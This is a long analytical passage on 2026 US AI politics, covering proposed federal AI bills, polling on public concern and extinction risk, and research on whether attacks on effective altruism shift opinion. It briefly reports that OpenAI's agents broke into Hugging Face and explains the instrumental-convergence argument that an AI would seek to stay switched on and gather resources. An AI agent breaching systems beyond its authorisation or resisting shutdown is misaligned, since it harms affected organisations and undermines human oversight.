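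By 4 December three more proposals were circulating, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

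The charge of regulatory capture helped keep these ideas from becoming law, but probably only a little. It gave Johnson a respectable reason to leave the matter to the companies, and it let Republicans oppose regulation in the name of protecting startups. Trump's opposition mattered more because, as Basu pointed out, any serious bill would have to survive his veto. Trump had revoked Biden's order and tried to stop the states from regulating AI long before Amodei called for a slowdown, so he would very likely have rejected such a bill even if Sacks had kept quiet.

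The charge did not stop the companies from pausing or letting evaluators in, or members of Congress from writing stricter bills than the companies had asked for. The industry had spent two years seeking a law that would override stronger state laws, but none of the three newest proposals would do so. Amodei wanted AI companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, while the SAFE AI Act would make them liable for accidental harm their models cause to third parties.

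## What the public thinks about AI risk

Most Americans want the government to be stricter with AI companies. In September 2026, 86% of adults supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a few months earlier, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

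Polls about AI measure at least five different things: general concern, the view that AI is moving too fast, belief that it may cause a catastrophe, support for particular rules, and how important people think AI is compared with other issues. Polls find large majorities on some of these and no majority on others, but campaigners often quote a poll about one as if it were about another.

### General concern and the pace of AI

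Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited.

Questions without a middle answer produce larger majorities. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults about concern and excitement separately, and found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited.

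The same poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about AI's overall effect and also let people answer that it does equal amounts of both. That answer drew 52%, while only 39% said AI did more harm. Politicians can therefore find a poll to support either the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good or the claim that most don't.

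More people think AI is moving too fast than are mainly worried about it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported a similar share, 63%, in a February survey of 5,119 adults. The share was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026), but almost everyone in that poll gave an opinion, while 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Excluding those respondents, Pew's figure would be 75%.

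More people want AI development to slow down than to stop. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll that offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow their development of powerful systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference that month.

### Belief in extinction

The September poll also found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fewer than half as many seem to expect extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,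 oppose more data centers*).

Wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be concerned but would not call it likely. The 73% figure shows that the fear has spread far beyond AI safety advocates, but it doesn't show how likely people think extinction is.

The 27% of voters who answered "likely" are more pessimistic than many of the advocates. "Likely" normally means more than 50%, while Evan Hubinger's estimate in September was above 10%. Some of these voters were probably expressing dislike of AI rather than making a forecast.

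People also worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52% in a September poll) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a strong reason to worry about autonomous agents.

### Support for rules

Support for regulation is higher than general concern and has remained strong in every recent poll. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February to March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% too much. In the ABC poll in October, two-thirds thought the government was not doing enough. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

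The 86% who supported independent standards in September had heard that these might slow development. People who already think AI is moving too fast would see that as a benefit, though it was meant as a drawback. A question about higher prices or worse products would have been a harder test of support.

Voters agree much less about who should make the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Voters who agree that AI needs rules could still disagree about a bill that overrides state laws.

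The argument that a slowdown would help China has limited appeal. In the Fox poll, 80% preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

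### Salience

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not list AI among their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so made up about 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who listed AI. Expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked AI against other issues, which makes Blue Rose Research's low ranking of AI less surprising.

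One reason may be that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In the March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally.

Chapman University's survey of Americans' fears found in the spring of 2026 that AI "harming the political process" ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But someone can be very frightened of AI and still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices, particularly if neither candidate has a plan for AI.

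Jain's and Chapman's surveys both came before the Hugging Face incident and the executives' calls for a slowdown, so AI may matter more to voters now. The November exit polls don't settle this because their questions were about data centres. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, AI could quickly become a major issue after a disaster.

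### The harms people fear most

Job loss ranks at or near the top of almost every list of the public's concerns about AI. *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* (Renbarger, 2026) reviewed 13 polls and concluded that losing jobs was the biggest fear "hands down". Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

The exact order of people's concerns about AI depends on which ones a poll lists. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 77% were concerned about political chaos, 71% about permanent job losses and 61% about AI's electricity use, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In the ABC poll, hacking came first, with 73% seeing a high risk, ahead of job losses at 65%. When a poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked for people's single biggest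 concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

Extinction consistently ranks below other risks in polls. It had the smallest share of respondents among the five risks reported from the ABC poll. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general. It found that 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but 41% about a technology ending the human race.

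People can fear both that AI will take their jobs and that it will threaten humanity. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land."

### Trends since 2023

Pollsters have seldom asked the same question about AI for long, as Our World in Data points out, so most results can't be compared with 2023. Pew's question is the best exception. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

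| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern about AI jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Fox found a clearer increase, with 63% of voters extremely or very worried in December 2025, 7 points more than two years before.

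Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a growing backlash in May. That description fits the previous year better than the period since 2023. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the backlash may have come from people who had been undecided.

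Young adults' views of AI have changed the most. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In a separate Gallup survey of Generation Z, quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, the share who were excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who were angry about it rose from 22% to 31%. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 13 points in one year, to 75%.

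### Republicans and Democrats

Pew's national average has held steady while Republicans and Democrats have moved in opposite directions. In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was 1 point in 2025, and by 2026 Republicans were 7 points less likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned.

Most of the change came from people with strong political views. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Committed partisans seem to have been following their leaders, since Trump had made AI dominance a national goal and many of his Silicon Valley allies were investing in AI. But the figures could also reflect what Democrats think of those investors.

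Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the danger is. In a September 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

Most Republicans still support regulation. Majorities thought the government was doing too little in the Annenberg survey (53%), the March Quinnipiac poll (59%) and the ABC poll (54%). Among Democrats, the figures were 77%, 88% and 80%. The gap between the parties probably exaggerates their disagreement about AI, because people may also be judging Trump when they say whether the government is doing enough.

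Even so, AI divides the parties less than most issues do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey. In the ABC poll, about half of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% trusted the Republicans more. The two parties had been roughly level in April.

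### How wording and sponsors affect the results

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), the pro-regulation group that had polled Californians on SB 1047, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

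Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a nearly identical ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban was therefore three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. Bernie Sanders could cite the first result to support his bill to ban superintelligence, and his opponents could cite the second. The second is closer to the choice Congress faces, because most members who want to regulate AI are proposing standards.

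In AIPI's most impressive result, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Few opponents of regulation defend such an extreme position in public, and even Leading the Future says it wants some federal rules. Respondents also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by a smaller margin of 65% to 22%. This second result is more useful to legislators because the White House and the companies agreed on voluntary measures.

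The institute also asked people to agree or disagree with single statements, and 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no downside, so they had little reason to disagree.

A sponsor's involvement does not always inflate a poll's results. The nonpartisan September poll found 86% support for independent safety standards, while AIPI found 71% support for mandatory safety tests before release. The questions differ, but these two results give little reason to think that AIPI manufactured the public support for regulation.

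AIPI's sample is a bigger worry. It came from online panels that anyone can join, and only 41% of voters under 35 in it were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those over 65. Pew, which recruits its panel at random, found that a majority of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, about the same share as among those over 65. In the ABC and AP-NORC polls, young adults were more negative than older ones. Online panels have a poor record of measuring young people's views, partly because some respondents rush through surveys for the reward, so AIPI's claim that age is the biggest divide on AI is probably wrong.

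Other advocacy groups have asked more leading questions. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults in 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% said yes and 17% said no. The 17% is surprising, because almost any technology could be used dangerously. An industry poll on SB 1047, by the California Chamber of Commerce, was at least as one-sided.

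Even pollsters with no stake in the result can tilt a question. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, or move fast and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% chose the first. Mentioning mistakes made the second option less appealing. Fox's question was fairer because it paired the fast option with the industry's best argument, competition with China, and respondents still chose caution by four to one.

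### Whether donors manufactured the public's dislike

These polls can also be used to test David Sacks's claim about "propaganda money". According to Roytburg, Sacks thought the money had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. If that campaign were the main cause of public concern, concern should have risen as the campaign grew, and people should mostly fear what the donors fear.

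Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people first used ChatGPT and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out, so either ChatGPT or the advocacy could have contributed. The years before and after are better evidence of advocacy's effect. In 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of AI safety advocates, Americans who were mainly concerned about AI already outnumbered those who were mainly excited by two to one. After 2023 the advocates gained allies and far more publicity, yet the share of Americans who were mainly concerned stayed between 50% and 52% in Pew's surveys.

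The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September, after the Hugging Face incident and that month's calls for a slowdown. If warnings on that scale did not raise the figure, it is hard to believe that think tank grants had done so earlier.

People's reasons for concern also count against Sacks. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that job loss was already one of the top reasons in 2021. The donors mainly funded work on catastrophic risks, which rank low on most lists of concerns, rather than campaigns about electricity bills. There is some overlap, because Dario Amodei has warned loudly about job losses as well as extinction. But workers can see without such warnings that AI able to write reports might replace people who do that work.

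The contrast with China that Sacks relied on may have more to do with trust in government than with what people have read about AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey that Renbarger cites, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People who expect their government to protect them have less reason to fear a new technology. Surveys in China also tend to reach richer and more urban people.

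Pew also asked people in 24 other countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of them than in the United States. But about half of Italians and Australians were more concerned than excited, as in the United States, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. The Canadian and Dutch figures in the survey Sacks cited also suggest that some other countries share Americans' concern.

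By March 2026 Sacks was instead blaming the heads of AI companies. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," he said, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). This explanation is more plausible than his first, since chief executives reach a much larger audience than safety researchers do. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, goes further and argues that the industry deliberately made itself look menacing to impress investors. Like Sacks's charge, this is a claim about motives and is just as hard to prove.

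Sacks's original claim is most plausible for the fear of extinction. People are more likely to get the idea that AI might wipe out humanity from films or from someone warning about it than from watching a chatbot write an email, and safety advocates have spent years giving such warnings. They are probably partly responsible for the 27% of voters who think extinction is likely, although nearly all of those voters said other issues mattered more.

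## Whether attacks on the movement change opinions

Since the collapse of FTX, critics have attacked effective altruism by name in newspapers, in Congress and eventually from the Pentagon, but most Americans would not have known what it was. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. It found that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but estimated that only 1 to 2% had actually heard of it.

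### How many people know the movement

The two figures differ because the survey checked people's answers, which most polls don't do. Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a list that included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented. More people claimed to know this phrase (8%) than "longtermism" (5%). They probably recognised the separate words and assumed they had heard the whole phrase before. Anyone who picked effective altruism then had to say whether they understood it and, if so, explain it in their own words. An answer passed a permissive test if it vaguely alluded to the movement's ideas. To pass the strict test, it had to state a core idea clearly or mention someone associated with the movement, even in connection with a scandal. Fewer than 1% passed the strict test.

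The movement's leading thinkers are no better known. William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom each had name recognition of 1 or 2%, about the same as a fake entry on the list. Four percent of respondents had heard of Open Philanthropy, but 20% had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, slightly more than had heard of Sam Altman.

Awareness had not reliably changed since the survey's previous wave in the summer of 2024, at the height of the fight over SB 1047. It may have risen since the 2025 survey, because David Sacks's attacks on Anthropic and Pete Hegseth's post about "effective altruism" came later. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025 but does not appear to have published newer figures on awareness.

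Among people who knew the movement, 65 to 70% liked it and 20 to 28% disliked it. These percentages are rough because only 56 to 112 people, 1 to 2% of the 5,600 surveyed, knew it. *Pulse 2024* found that 51% of those who passed the strict test in the 2024 wave were positive and 38% negative, but with so few people the improvement could easily be chance. Those who had heard of FTX rated the movement significantly lower than those who had not. This is consistent with the scandal having hurt its reputation, though people who follow financial news may differ in other ways too.

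The researchers gave everyone else a short description of effective altruism, which mentioned comparing charities, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. After reading it, 57% felt positive and 7% negative. Democrats liked it more than Republicans did (67% compared with 50%), and only 10% of Republicans disliked it. Support had slipped a little since 2024, most among Republicans. But the description was friendly, and people who first hear of the movement from Hegseth will get a different impression.

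The movement's reputation may have little effect on national opinion. Suppose 2% of adults know of effective altruism and all of them support strict rules for AI. If an attack turned them all against the rules, national support would fall by two points, perhaps from 70% to 68%, which a typical poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect. The actual drop would be smaller, because some of those people already disliked the movement and others would ignore the attack.

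This limit applies only to people who knew the movement beforehand. An attack can also reach people who have never heard of it if it uses a label they already dislike or comes from a politician they trust.

### Labels and party loyalty

Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", an insult his supporters could understand without knowing anything about effective altruism. "Doomer" and "cult" also need no explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how these words affect support for AI safety, but Rethink Priorities has tested the names that the movement uses for itself.

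In one of several pilot studies, about 1,200 British adults rated causes and ideas, each with a short description. "AI safety" was among the three best liked, together with pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risks. Effective altruism came slightly lower and longtermism far lower. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would prefer even the second least popular item to longtermism. Critics who tie AI safety to effective altruism are therefore linking it to a slightly less popular name, while a link to longtermism could do more damage. Such preferences are hard to guess. Before the results came out, traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on six of the comparisons in these studies and got four wrong.

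Political scientists say people follow a party cue when they learn where their party stands on an issue and adjust their own views to match. Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI since 2023, which looks like an example. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 what would happen if a company adopted AI. The largest group, 37.5%, expected it to replace workers' skills and to benefit only companies. In the United States, members of this group were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020, but by 2026 Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats.

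Views of AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans rated the companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris poll, but that two years later Republicans' opinion of them had improved and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them.

Still, it is hard to attribute much of this to the attacks on safety advocates, because Trump's support for the industry could have shaped Republicans' views without them. Party cues may also be weaker in daily life than in the laboratory. *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarises a 2025 study by the political scientist Rasmus Skytte, which found that party cues in real news stories barely changed people's views on policy, although experiments with artificial material commonly find strong effects. Republican voters have also not followed their leaders on every question. The Institute for Family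 Studies (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in Republican states, and found that most wanted rules for AI at a time when party leaders were trying to override the states' laws.

Claims that donors bought a party's policy can make the party's supporters less likely to back it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when told that it had taken a position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. Democrats might therefore trust their party's AI policy less if they hear that effective altruist billionaires wrote it, as might Republicans if they hear about the investors behind Leading the Future.

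### Accusations of self-interest and bias

No published experiment appears to have shown people the main charges against the movement, such as the claim that effective altruists staged a coup at OpenAI or that Anthropic wants rules to shut out its rivals, and then asked what they think of AI risk. The September 2024 poll on SB 1047 came fairly close by telling voters who was on each side, but it also gave them new arguments.

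The closest experiment on motives did not involve AI. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students scientific claims that were invented or obscure, so that nobody would have a firm opinion beforehand. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a damaging sentence, such as one saying that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the powder's maker for over eight years. Students rated the claim, not the scientist, on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each kind of attack lowered the average rating.

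| What students learned | Fall in support for the claim |
|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 |

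The conflict of interest lowered opinions about as much as a real flaw in the research did. The falls were 0.41 and 0.44 standard deviations respectively, both moderate effects, and the difference between them could be chance. The accusations of incompetence had almost no effect. If people treat AI risk the same way, accusing safety advocates of being "paid to be doomers" is more effective than calling them fools.

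The students had only the scientist's word for the claim, so their reaction was reasonable. People hearing about AI risk in 2026 have more evidence, including their own use of chatbots and news that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also hear replies from the people accused, which the students did not. The experiment probably overstates how much the same accusation would reduce belief in a well-known argument about AI, though it may be a fair guide to the effect on people hearing the argument for the first time.

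A charge of political bias also has a measurable effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, and tried to correct it over three rounds. Some of them first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut its persuasive effect by 28%, so a conversation that would normally have moved someone 10 points towards the right answer would move them about 7. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made a similar accusation when they described AI safety as a project of the left. The result suggests that a partisan charge makes a message less persuasive but doesn't remove its effect, though people may forgive a chatbot more or less easily than an advocacy group.

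The charge of regulatory capture could even increase support for regulation, because anyone who believes it must also believe that a large AI company is trying to deceive the public. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who trusted the fossil fuel industry less were more willing to regulate it, and predicts the same pattern for AI. Several critics on the left reasoned this way about the 2026 calls for a slowdown. Sacks wanted people to conclude that the government should leave AI companies alone, but that doesn't obviously follow from hearing that the companies are dishonest.

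### Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

AI ethics scholars make a different accusation, that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI destroying humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

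Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly, by 0.18 points. The second experiment supported the ethics scholars somewhat, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. There was no such drop in the third experiment, the largest. The researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests three or four will look significant by luck, so the second experiment's unrepeated result deserves little weight.

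Participants in every group still thought present harms more likely than existential ones. The two concerns also did not compete in Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, in which about 2,800 people rated statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3. Concern about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, the statement that AI poses severe dangers averaged 1.2, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. A statement in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety seems to be largely among professionals.

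These results don't settle the scholars' complaint, because much of it was about institutions. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research can't give the same million to research on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise says that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The results also can't show what years of coverage would do, because they come from five headlines read once.

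### Messages that compete with the warnings

Critics who mock the fear of extinction may be attacking the advocates' least persuasive message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

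All four researchers work for campaign groups, a communications agency or a think tank, and they want to mobilise the public. They also take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But the test only compared messages with each other and did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, so a message could come last and still persuade people. The result does suggest that a voter who worries mainly about her job would remain almost as worried after hearing that doomers are a cult.

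Promises about AI may reduce support for regulation more than insults do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. Borwein and colleagues also told some of their respondents about AI's potential benefits for different kinds of workers, but this hardly changed how they expected AI to affect the economy.

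Ordinary arguments against regulation have limited effect when people also hear arguments for it. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), respondents read background information and then arguments for and against each policy. They were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals for domestic rules (University of Maryland, 2025).

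There is little reason to think that attacks on the movement have changed many voters' minds about AI. Most voters did not know whom the critics were attacking, and they had worries about AI that did not come from the movement. Trump's hostility toward the movement may have reassured some Republicans, but nobody has separated its effect from that of his enthusiasm for AI.

### AI experts and a Harvard audience

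People who know more about AI might react differently. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate them. Many did not know the advocates' arguments well, and 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or heard only the name. The term refers to the advocates' central argument, that almost any goal would give an AI reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

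Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in respondents' answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Field then asked respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's views, though only 87 people got that far, too few to detect a small effect. If arguments for AI safety hardly move experts, insults may not either, but Field did not test insults.

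The bigger problem is that the respondents may be unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so the 77% who agreed are about 85 people. If everyone who didn't reply disagreed with them, the true share would be 8%, and if everyone who didn't reply agreed, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who care about AI safety are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, through the AI safety fellowship that paid for the study.

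A Harvard audience was easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the views of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

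Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An argument plausibly has the largest effect when people first hear it, and the same may be true of an attack on the people making the argument.

This audience was even less typical than Field's experts. They had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so they did not represent Harvard, let alone the country. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and that half would include anyone who left early in annoyance. There was no comparison group, and the speaker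 was one of the study's two authors. The results show that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in about an hour, but not whether the worry lasts or would persist after a rebuttal from someone like Sacks.

### Journalists and officials

An attack on effective altruism is more likely to change the opinions of people who know what it is. In Rethink Priorities' survey, awareness was higher among men, high earners, people aged 25 to 45 and graduates of elite universities. Many congressional aides, technology reporters and startup investors fit this description. The attack may therefore mean a lot to the people who draft AI bills and write about them, even if it means nothing to 98% of voters, though no survey has measured how many of these people know the movement or what they think of it.

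The opinions of elites also matter more than the public's. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely determine what happens on issues the public gives low priority, and AI still ranked low for most voters in 2026. A senator who decides that AI safety is a donors' project can block a bill without losing many votes over it.

Some experts were suspicious before anyone spoke of a coup at OpenAI. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), published nine days before the company's board fired Altman, found that 56% of computer science professors at top American research universities thought AI executives were being disingenuous when they called for regulation. The professors were judging executives, not safety advocates, and someone who thought Altman insincere could still want the regulation he was asking for.

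Officials such as Ted Cruz, Sacks and Hegseth have repeated the accusations, but all three had other reasons for what they did, and politicians may repeat an accusation because it suits a position they already hold. It would be better evidence that the attacks change opinions if an official dropped their support for AI regulation after learning who was paying for the campaign. There is no clear public example of this from the fights over SB 1047, preemption and the Pentagon's contracts, although an official who quietly stopped returning advocates' calls would leave no record. At least one politician, Mike Rogers of Michigan, said that Dario Amodei's September essay had moved him the other way.

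## How safety advocates changed their approach

Between 2023 and 2026, many AI safety advocates distanced themselves from effective altruism, talked less about extinction, found allies far from Silicon Valley, and began protesting in the streets. The attacks on them may have been one cause, but advocates more often said that private advice had stopped working or that they needed support from people who would never care much about the original arguments.

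### Distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders played down their links to effective altruism well before Pete Hegseth used the label against them. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, Anthropic's in-house philosopher, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

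These were odd things to say, given both women's ties to effective altruism. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him that January without announcing it. Askell used to be married to William MacAskill. Some effective altruists accused the company of a lack of candour. Others pointed out that Amodei had gone on to compare the connection to sharing parts of a political ideology without being affiliated with it. That describes many people in AI safety fairly well, and it was a better answer than claiming not to know much about the subject.

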